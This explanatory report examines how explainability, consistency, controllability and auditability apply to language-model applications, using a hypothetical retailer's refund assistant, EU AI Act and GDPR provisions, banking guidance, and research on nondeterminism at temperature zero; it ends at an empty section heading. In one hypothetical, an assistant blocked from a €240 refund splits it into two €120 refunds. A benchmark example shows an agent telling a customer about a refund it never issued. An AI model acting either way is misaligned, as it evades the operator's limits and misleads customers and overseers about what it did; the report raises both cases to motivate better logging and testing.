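# Explainability, consistency, controllability and auditability as requirements for enterprise AI systems

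## What the four requirements mean for a language-model application

Regulators, customers and companies' own risk departments ask for explainability, consistency, controllability and auditability in software built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Explainability is how well people can learn why a system gave an output, in a form they can use. Consistency is how similarly the system treats the same or equivalent requests across runs, wordings and time. Controllability is how far an organisation can direct the system, limit what it may do, and stop it, correct it or take over from it. Auditability means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to reconstruct and judge what happened.

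Companies usually offer customers a language-model application, which combines a model with instructions, document search, tools, checks and logs, rather than the model alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a deployed system as including data, software, memory and human oversight as well as the model. Often one firm (the provider) supplies the model and another (the deployer) uses it, so the organisation responsible for the application may be unable to inspect or alter the model. Each of the four requirements can therefore apply to the model or to the application, and one can meet a requirement that the other does not.

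### The parts of an application

A hypothetical online retailer has a returns assistant on its website that answers questions from the retailer's policy document and can issue refunds. The policy grants a full refund on faulty goods within 30 days of delivery; last year's version allowed 14 days. A member of staff must approve any refund above €200. A customer writes that a €240 espresso machine delivered 20 days ago leaks, and asks for a refund.

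The application puts that message after the system prompt, the standing instructions that the retailer wrote in advance and sends with every conversation. The retail rules in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, are an example. The agent must identify the customer by e-mail address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. It may serve only one customer per conversation. Before a return, or any other change to the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. It should transfer the customer to a human only when the request is outside what it can do.

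Next the application searches the policy document and adds the passages that seem relevant. This design, in which the model answers using documents the system has fetched, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says RAG is meant to improve accuracy and reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong statements. RAG also creates a new way to fail. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician then follows, although no single component seems to have broken. In the retailer's case, the superseded document would be last year's policy, and the customer at day 20 would be refused.

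The model now receives all this text as a sequence of tokens, the units in which it takes in and produces text. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Developers first train such models to predict the next word from the words before it, as Anthropic explains in its documentation, and then train them further to follow instructions better. To write an answer, the model scores every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

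A setting called temperature affects how the software picks a token. If token *i* has score $s_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is $e^{s_i/T} / \sum_j e^{s_j/T}$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked. Its chance rises to 88% at 0.5, falls to 62% at 2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable, but the higher-scoring token can still be wrong.

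Some of the text the model produces is for the customer, and some is a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a function, such as "issue refund", and includes details such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software then carries it out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* says that tools extend an agent's capabilities "by using APIs from underlying applications or systems". An API is the interface through which one program operates another. Tool calls turn a chatbot into an agent. OpenAI's *Building agents* defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools that takes action on the user's behalf, and does not count a system that only answers questions.

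The distinction matters in practice because what an agent says can differ from what it does. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on simulated customer-relations work, including retail, and graded the database records and tool calls as well as the replies. In 650 runs, the reply passed but the overall task failed. The paper's standard example is an agent that tells a customer about a refund without having called the refund tool.

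The application checks the tool call before it pays any money. A few lines of ordinary code can confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that it arrived within the last 30 days and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. At €240 the refund also needs human approval, so the application holds it until an employee accepts or rejects it. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises developers to have agents escalate high-risk decisions, such as large refunds. Finally, the log should hold a trace of the request: the inputs, the documents fetched, the model calls, the tool calls, the approval and the output, in order.

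Real requests go through these stages more than once. The assistant looks up the order, gets a result, asks the customer to confirm, and only then calls the refund tool. The systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested averaged about two to eight tool calls per task, and even the one that used the fewest tokens needed about 24,000 per task. They also note that the same model can behave differently when the set of tools or the rules for routing requests change. Pan and colleagues write that after any change to a prompt, policy, model or tool, test evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer hold.

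### Explainable and plausible

ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Current language models, considered alone, do badly on this definition. The specification uses the term "opaque box" for a model whose structure does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. It notes that millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible, and language models have billions.

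The refund can still be traced without looking inside the model. The order record gives the delivery date, the retrieved passage gives the 30-day limit, the code compared the two, and a named employee approved the payment. How much such a trace explains depends on which part of the application made the decision. If the code determines eligibility, the reason for the decision is in the code. If the retailer lets the model decide whether a leak counts as a fault or as wear and tear, the trace shows what text the model was given and what it proposed, but not why it proposed it.

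Asking the assistant for its reasons does not reliably fill that gap, because the reasons it gives may fit the decision, and even cite the correct clause, without having caused it. ISO/IEC distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a *justification*, which is sufficient to support the decision but assumes nothing about what actually affected it. Under the specification, both count as explanations, and an explanation for end users may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. An application could therefore meet the standard's definition with a plausible account that is not faithful, meaning that it does not report what actually produced the output.

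*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) would close the loophole by counting information as an explanation only if it is "provably correct" and measurably helps its recipient to understand. Its examples are a smart coffee machine and a traffic management system, and it assumes that an explanation can draw on a correct model of the system it describes. The retailer's date check fits that assumption well enough, but no comparable description exists for the language model's own choices, so the definition would exclude much of what assistants say about themselves. The paper also points out that the explaining system and the explained system need not be the same. The retailer can therefore use a separate program that works from the trace to explain a refund, without relying on the assistant's own account.

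The requirement "the assistant must be explainable" gives developers little guidance on what to build, whichever definition a company adopts. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that a requirement must specify who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how someone will verify it. The retailer might require the assistant to include the policy clause and the delivery date in any reply that refuses a refund, and might check both against the trace in a monthly sample.

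### Consistent and correct

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as the same behaviour when a system runs several times under identical conditions. The idea comes from safety engineering, where flight-critical software, for example, has to behave deterministically. The paper separates the outcome from the trajectory, the series of actions that led to it. Two runs may both end in a €240 refund, although one verified the customer's identity first and the other looked up the order first. The paper classes stability under rewording ("cancel my subscription" against "end my plan") as robustness. An ordinary customer would call both consistency, and the term is used here in that wider sense.

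A model is consistent if the same input text always produces the same output text. The retailer, however, cares that the same case always gets the same decision, and neither kind of consistency guarantees the other. The assistant may word every reply differently while the code computes the same refund each time. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, the decision may change because someone edited the policy document.

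Consistency also does not imply correctness. An assistant that always retrieves last year's policy will wrongly turn away every customer at day 20. Rabanser and colleagues built their measure to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt scores as fully consistent on it. A steady average can also hide inconsistency. In two successive rounds of the 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the leading system passed 480 each time, but 15 tasks that had passed in the first round failed in the second, and 15 that had failed passed. The retailer's managers would not see the new failures if they looked only at the total.

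### Controllable and obedient

ISO/IEC (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller can be a person or another piece of software, but it must be outside the system, since under this definition an AI system "does not control itself". The system must be able to present its state to the controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions.

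A retailer that writes "never refund more than €200 without approval" into the standing instructions is only asking the model to comply. The model may do so in nearly every conversation, but the retailer has control only when the refund tool rejects the larger amount whatever the model produces, and when an employee can see the pending refund and stop it. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent instructions as detailed as a new employee would get, but no more authority than "an untrusted service account", and enforcing the limits through permissions and gates outside its reach. With a model alone, the retailer can adjust only the wording and a few settings, so the application has to provide these controls.

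Good behaviour in testing doesn't show whether the application enforces a limit or the model merely stayed within it. For example, a month of trials might produce no unapproved refund above the limit. Banerjee and colleagues explain that when a forbidden action doesn't occur, the model may have rejected it, the model may have failed to act at all, or the routing may never have made the necessary tool available. Only the last is a limit that the application imposes from outside the model. Failure to act is quite common. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems respected all of them in 91.2% of runs but met the full requirements of the task in only 66.8%, so in many runs they broke no prohibition but left work undone or did it wrongly.

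### Auditable and audited

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that company documents tend to confuse. The goal is accountability, which means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened and judging it. An auditor has to find out which actions the system took and under what circumstances, compare them with the policy, identify who was answerable for them, and check that the records are reliable.

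A log can easily lose the context of an action. Suppose the assistant tries to refund €240, the check blocks it, and the assistant then issues two refunds of €120. A log of successful calls would contain only two small payments, each within the limit. Missing fields cause a similar problem. If the log has no field for approvals, whether a large refund was approved is what Nian and colleagues call *undecidable* from the record, however many entries the log holds. A retailer must therefore know which rules it will want to check before it decides what to record.

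An application can be auditable even if nobody has ever audited it. Conversely, a firm can pass a yearly review of its procedures and still be unable to reconstruct one disputed refund, because auditors cannot recover fields that the system never captured. A model's parameters keep no record of the answers it has given, so the application has to store the model version, the settings and the exact input if anyone is to examine those answers later. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but good records do not by themselves oblige anyone to read them or to compensate the customer.

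### How the properties depend on one another

The other three properties depend on the trace. Without it, nobody can test an explanation against events, compare two runs, or confirm that a stop order took effect. Controls can also add evidence to the trace, since a gate that holds a refund can record the decision at the same moment. Consistency makes the auditor's work easier because, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, varying sequences of actions complicate compliance auditing. ISO/IEC considers controllability especially relevant where a technique cannot provide full explainability, and treats it as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

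Some pairs of requirements can also conflict. Consistency can conflict with controllability because every correction changes how the system treats the next customer. Explainability can conflict with auditability because a shopper needs a short, usable reason, while an auditor needs the full record. Explainability can also weaken control, since an explanation detailed enough to show how a fraud check works may help people evade it.

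## What laws, supervisors and standards ask for

Legislators, financial supervisors and standards bodies all ask for explainability, consistency, controllability and auditability, but they seldom say which should take priority when two conflict. Their texts are good evidence of what an organisation has to do, but not of whether doing it works. For example, a legislature can require a company to put a trained person in charge of an AI system, but only an experiment can show whether that person notices the system's mistakes.

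### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains some of the most detailed demands. Most of them apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam marking and judging people's creditworthiness. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that is covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

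The online retailer's returns assistant is in neither group. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides by Commission officials, gives customer-service chatbots as an example of AI that is not high-risk. Ordinary consumer law still governs what the assistant tells customers, and the Act's transparency rules require that customers know they are dealing with an AI. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

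The retailer's position changes if it also sells on credit and uses a language-model application to judge whether a shopper can afford the instalments, because that use is on the Annex III list. The retailer can't assume that the developer of the underlying model carries all the provider's duties. Under the legal definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider includes any organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A company that builds a credit assistant on a bought-in model may therefore be both provider and deployer.

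The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden heavier than legislators had expected.

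Operators of systems already in use by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if they later make significant changes to the design, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, so a retailer with an older credit assistant could have a legal reason to delay an upgrade.

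### Explanations for deployers and for the people affected

The Act deals separately with the organisation using a system and the person affected by it. For the organisation, *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

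A deployer can interpret an output without knowing what caused it. If the credit assistant rates a shopper 3 out of 10, the retailer's staff can interpret the rating once they know what the scale means, how often low-rated shoppers default and for which shoppers the rating is unreliable. They still won't know why this shopper got a 3. Providers can probably meet much of Article 13 with good documentation, even if the model's workings remain opaque.

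The person refused credit has a different right. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering both the part that the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
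- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The retailer would have to tell the shopper whether the assistant summarised the application, recommended a refusal or made the decision itself. It would also have to give the basis for the decision, such as two missed payments. The trace contains much of this information. The article does not mention the model's internal reasons.

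Article 86 currently has no practical effect. Commission officials discussing the proposal explained in the 2025 slides that the article may already formally apply, but that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The adopted regulation postpones the same rules, so their reasoning still holds.

Even after December 2027, the right will apply only where EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a similar one. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and may have limited practical impact. However, the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes based on a system's output. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that difference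 in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 would therefore matter most where staff use the output as one consideration among several.

The GDPR already applies, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in an Austrian case, which its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it neither gave the customer that information nor adequately explained why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice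 what the firm had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice answered that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The description must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

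The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must be faithful as well as plausible. The case concerned a credit score, and the Court did not discuss language models. If the same standard applies to language models, a retailer can't safely pass on whatever reason its assistant writes for a refusal. The Court's suggestion about different data is easier to carry out. The retailer can raise the shopper's income in the input, run the case again and see whether the answer changes. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the retailer would have to run both versions several times to tell the effect of income from chance.

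### Consistent performance, and whether explanations must be consistent

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This wording doesn't cover explanations, so it doesn't support the claim in some papers that the Act requires explanations to be consistent. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, and Article 86 requires clear and meaningful explanations, but neither mentions consistency.

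There are two better arguments for the claim. First, the European Commission's text of *Recital 74* is broader than Article 15, since it says that high-risk systems "should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle" before it mentions accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not add a duty. Second, Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system". If the credit assistant gave two identical applicants different reasons, that could count as an inconsistency, but this reading treats an explanation as part of the system's performance, which the article does not do. An applicant who received contradictory reasons could more simply complain under Article 86 that the explanation was not clear.

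The Act does not plainly require consistent decisions either. Suppose the credit assistant is right about 90% of applicants every month, but sometimes accepts a shopper on one run and refuses the same shopper on the next. The provider could argue that the assistant performs consistently in terms of accuracy. A regulator might reply that a robust system should not change its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Article 15 does not settle the matter and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

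The only accuracy figure that the article requires is set by the provider, which must declare it in the instructions along with the metrics it used. A deployer can compare its own results with that figure, although a cautious provider may declare a low one. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the initial assessment. This is useful for language-model applications, whose behaviour may change when a model developer replaces one version with another, but it helps less when the application's provider did not foresee the change.

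### Human oversight and the means to stop

The Act is more specific about control. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies;
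- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Those last two powers amount to controllability as ISO/IEC defines it, so the provider has to build them into the application rather than rely on the prompt.

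A "safe state" is harder to define for an agent. If an employee stops the credit assistant after it has approved a loan but before it has recorded the repayment plan, the customer could have money but no agreed terms. The provider therefore has to decide in advance which steps the application must complete or undo together. Article 14 doesn't explain how to do this and sets no time limit for halting the system.

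The EU AI Act's article on human oversight sets a specific number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have each verified it. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The retailer therefore needs another way to sell on credit, or it will be reluctant to switch the assistant off. When the GDPR permits a solely automated decision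 about someone, that person usually has the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on controllability, breaks intervention into engineering problems. It covers observing and changing the system's state, and transferring control between the system and a person or another controller. For control transfer, it addresses the process, the resources it requires and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. It also covers approaches to verification and validation.

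These headings cover practical questions that Article 14 leaves open. For the retailer, the cost of a handover would include the minutes an employee spends reading the conversation before deciding anything, while the customer waits. A busy shop could have a working stop button but too few employees to take over from the assistant. Verification would mean stopping the assistant at different points in a transaction and checking the order and payment records afterwards. The specification is voluntary, and following it does not by itself give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. That presumption comes from following European harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal, or common specifications that the Commission adopts.

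### Logs and access to them

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems technically allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

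For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant. A credit assistant's log could record every tool call and still leave out the retrieved policy passages or the name of the employee who approved a refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to inadequate oversight.

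That account convincingly describes what an investigator would want, and the monitoring purposes in Article 12 give it some support. It is weaker as a reading of the legal minimum. The legislators expressly required records to name the human verifiers for biometric systems, which suggests that they chose not to require this for every system.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep them with the documentation those rules require. Six months may be too short for some disputes because Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. A shopper might ask about a refusal eight months later, when the retailer has already deleted the logs. The retailer could avoid this by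 setting an "appropriate" retention period that covers the time when complaints are likely.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, more power to obtain evidence from companies. The office can order companies in its remit to give it access to their systems, explain them, and retain the data and documents it needs. It can also inspect their premises. Its remit includes systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same provider or by another company in its corporate group. National authorities will generally supervise a retailer that builds on another firm's model instead.

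### Banking supervisors

US banks had detailed guidance on this kind of oversight long before chatbots. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly, and the Federal Reserve numbered it SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one well enough for an outsider to understand its workings and limits. Banks were also to have the models questioned by independent experts with the standing to force changes, a practice the agencies called "effective challenge". Validation had to cover a model's conceptual soundness, its continuing performance and how its outputs compared with real outcomes.

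The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps much of this structure but gives banks more latitude. It is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. It also recommends that banks validate vendor products, even though the vendor may withhold the code and data.

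A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank ran an assistant like the retailer's, the guidance would cover neither the language model nor the few lines of code that check its refunds. It would still cover a conventional statistical credit score. The old guidance was also an awkward fit for assistants, since it defined a model by its quantitative estimates and an assistant mostly produces text.

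The excluded systems are still regulated. The Federal Reserve expects banks to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, a lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they may ask for these. This applies whether a person, a formula or a language model assessed the application. Banks lack supervisory guidance on how to validate a language model for such work. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned "in the near future" to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

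Canada's federal financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a revised Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, so Canadian institutions can't treat AI as a separate matter. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities but can't bind firms or governments, examined AI in finance in a November 2024 report.

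### Voluntary frameworks and measurable thresholds

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers all four properties. It organises the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a system works, from interpretability, which concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. By these definitions, Article 13 of the AI Act mostly requires interpretability. The framework also calls for means to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. It does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so two companies can both follow it and tolerate very different error rates.

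Few of these texts supply a figure that a tester could use to pass or fail a language-model application:

| Property | Source | Binding? | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Explainability | AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, in practice from December 2027 | None |
| Explainability | GDPR, with the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling | Yes, now | None |
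| Consistency | AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None set; the provider declares its own accuracy level |
| Controllability | AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two human verifiers for remote biometric identification; otherwise none |
| Controllability | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | No | No general figure |
| Auditability | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs kept for at least six months, with exceptions |
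| Several | SR 26-2 | No; excludes generative and agentic AI | None |
| Several | Guideline E-23 | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 | No general figure |
| All four | NIST framework | No | None; each organisation sets its own risk tolerance |

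## Tests of whether the same request gets the same answer

The main laws and standards set no limit on how often a system may change its answer to the same request. Researchers can measure how often this happens by sending a request many times and comparing the results. They have found variation even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The retailer's returns assistant might therefore word its reply differently, or even reach a different decision, when given the same request under the same settings.

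### Why output varies at temperature zero

Language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a three-digit format, in which the sum of 1230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250. Because any addition can lose digits this way, the order of the additions can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, rounding removes the 0.1 and the answer is 0. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

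A model scores each possible next token by adding up very long lists of numbers. Rounding differences in these sums are tiny and usually have no effect, because one token scores well above the rest. But if two tokens score 2.00001 and 2.00000, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The software then picks the other token, and the rest of the answer may change because each new token depends on the ones before it.

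Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, divide work among many parallel threads. Some GPU operations add up the threads' results in whatever order the threads finish, so the order of addition can change between two runs. However, the calculations with which a language model produces text typically include none of these operations, because programmers have found ways to fix the order with little loss of speed. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit every time, even though the chip was using floating-point numbers and many threads. The usual explanation for why the order of addition changes, that threads finish in a different order on each run, is therefore mostly wrong about language models.

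The main cause is that the number of requests a server handles together varies with traffic. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and the software chooses a fast way to do the arithmetic for a batch of that size. In a large batch, each processor core can work out whole sums by itself, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The retailer's assistant could give one answer at a busy lunchtime and another at three in the morning, although no information passes between the customers' requests.

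The server is deterministic in that the same set of simultaneous requests would produce the same results. But customers cannot see or control each other's requests, so the variation looks random to them. According to Thinking Machines, services that run on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition stays the same for every batch size. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard software divides the text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one time and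 a different number of pieces at another. The company instead fixed the size of the pieces, so that the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B at a temperature of zero. With standard software, the model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

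The repeatable version was slower. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention operation cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% more than the original. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed. The company had made little effort to optimise the code, so the lasting slowdown from repeatability is probably smaller than these figures.

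A deployer that rents a model through an API can set the temperature to zero if the provider allows it, but can't make the processing batch-invariant itself. It would have to ask the provider to do that or run an openly available model on its own machines. Even then, a different GPU or software version may round differently.

Batch invariance also helps only when the input text is identical, and two customers with the same leaking espresso machine will hardly ever write the same message. It is therefore more useful to testers and to auditors replaying logged requests than to a retailer that wants to treat similar customers alike.

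### What counts as the same answer

The eight answers that put Feynman's birth in "New York City" did not contradict the other 992, since Queens is part of the city. A test for identical text would still count them as different. Testers can compare two runs in at least four ways:

- **Identical text:** a program compares the replies character by character.
- **Same meaning:** a person or another model judges whether the replies agree, or a program compares the facts in them, such as amounts and cited documents.
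- **Same decision:** a program compares the recorded outcomes, such as a refund, a refusal or a transfer to an employee.
- **Same sequence of actions:** a program compares the tool calls in the two traces.

Similarity of wording is a poor measure of whether two replies make the same decision. "You are eligible for a refund" and "You are not eligible for a refund" differ by one word, while two replies that both grant the refund may share almost no sentences. For the retailer, the decision is the most important of the four, followed by the actions if its rules prescribe an order.

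Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs in two runs and the sequence in which the actions occur. The sequence measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. Two runs that issue the same refund but swap the order lookup and the identity check contain the same actions, so they score 1 for frequency. Turning one into the other takes two edits in a sequence of three, so they score 0.33 for sequence. The sequence score would matter to a retailer that forbids staff to open an order before verifying the customer.

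### Measuring whether outcomes repeat

For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each of $T$ tasks several times and record the share of runs that succeed, which is $p_1$ for the first task, $p_2$ for the second and so on. Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all the tasks:

$$\frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p = 0.5$. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task that succeeds half the time therefore scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

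Two other common measures are pass^k, the chance that all of *k* runs succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$ and pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

If the returns assistant handles a certain kind of refund correctly 90% of the time, its outcome consistency is $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2$, or 0.64. The probability that it handles five such refunds in a row correctly is 0.59, while the probability that it gets at least one of the five right is 0.99999. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second probability. That figure is relevant to a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works, but not to the retailer, whose customers each get only one attempt.

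| Hypothetical assistant | Success on one run | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Always fails | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Two of these assistants are 60% accurate but would need very different management. If an assistant always fails on the same tasks, the retailer can find those tasks and give them to employees, but if it may fail on any task, an employee has to check everything. The assistant that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so a buyer should never accept a consistency score without an accuracy figure.

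Tests with few runs also tend to overstate consistency. An assistant that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five test runs and so appearing perfectly consistent. Averaged over many such tasks, five runs each would give a consistency score of about 0.71 instead of the true 0.64. If every result were a coin toss, the score would be about 0.2 instead of 0.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

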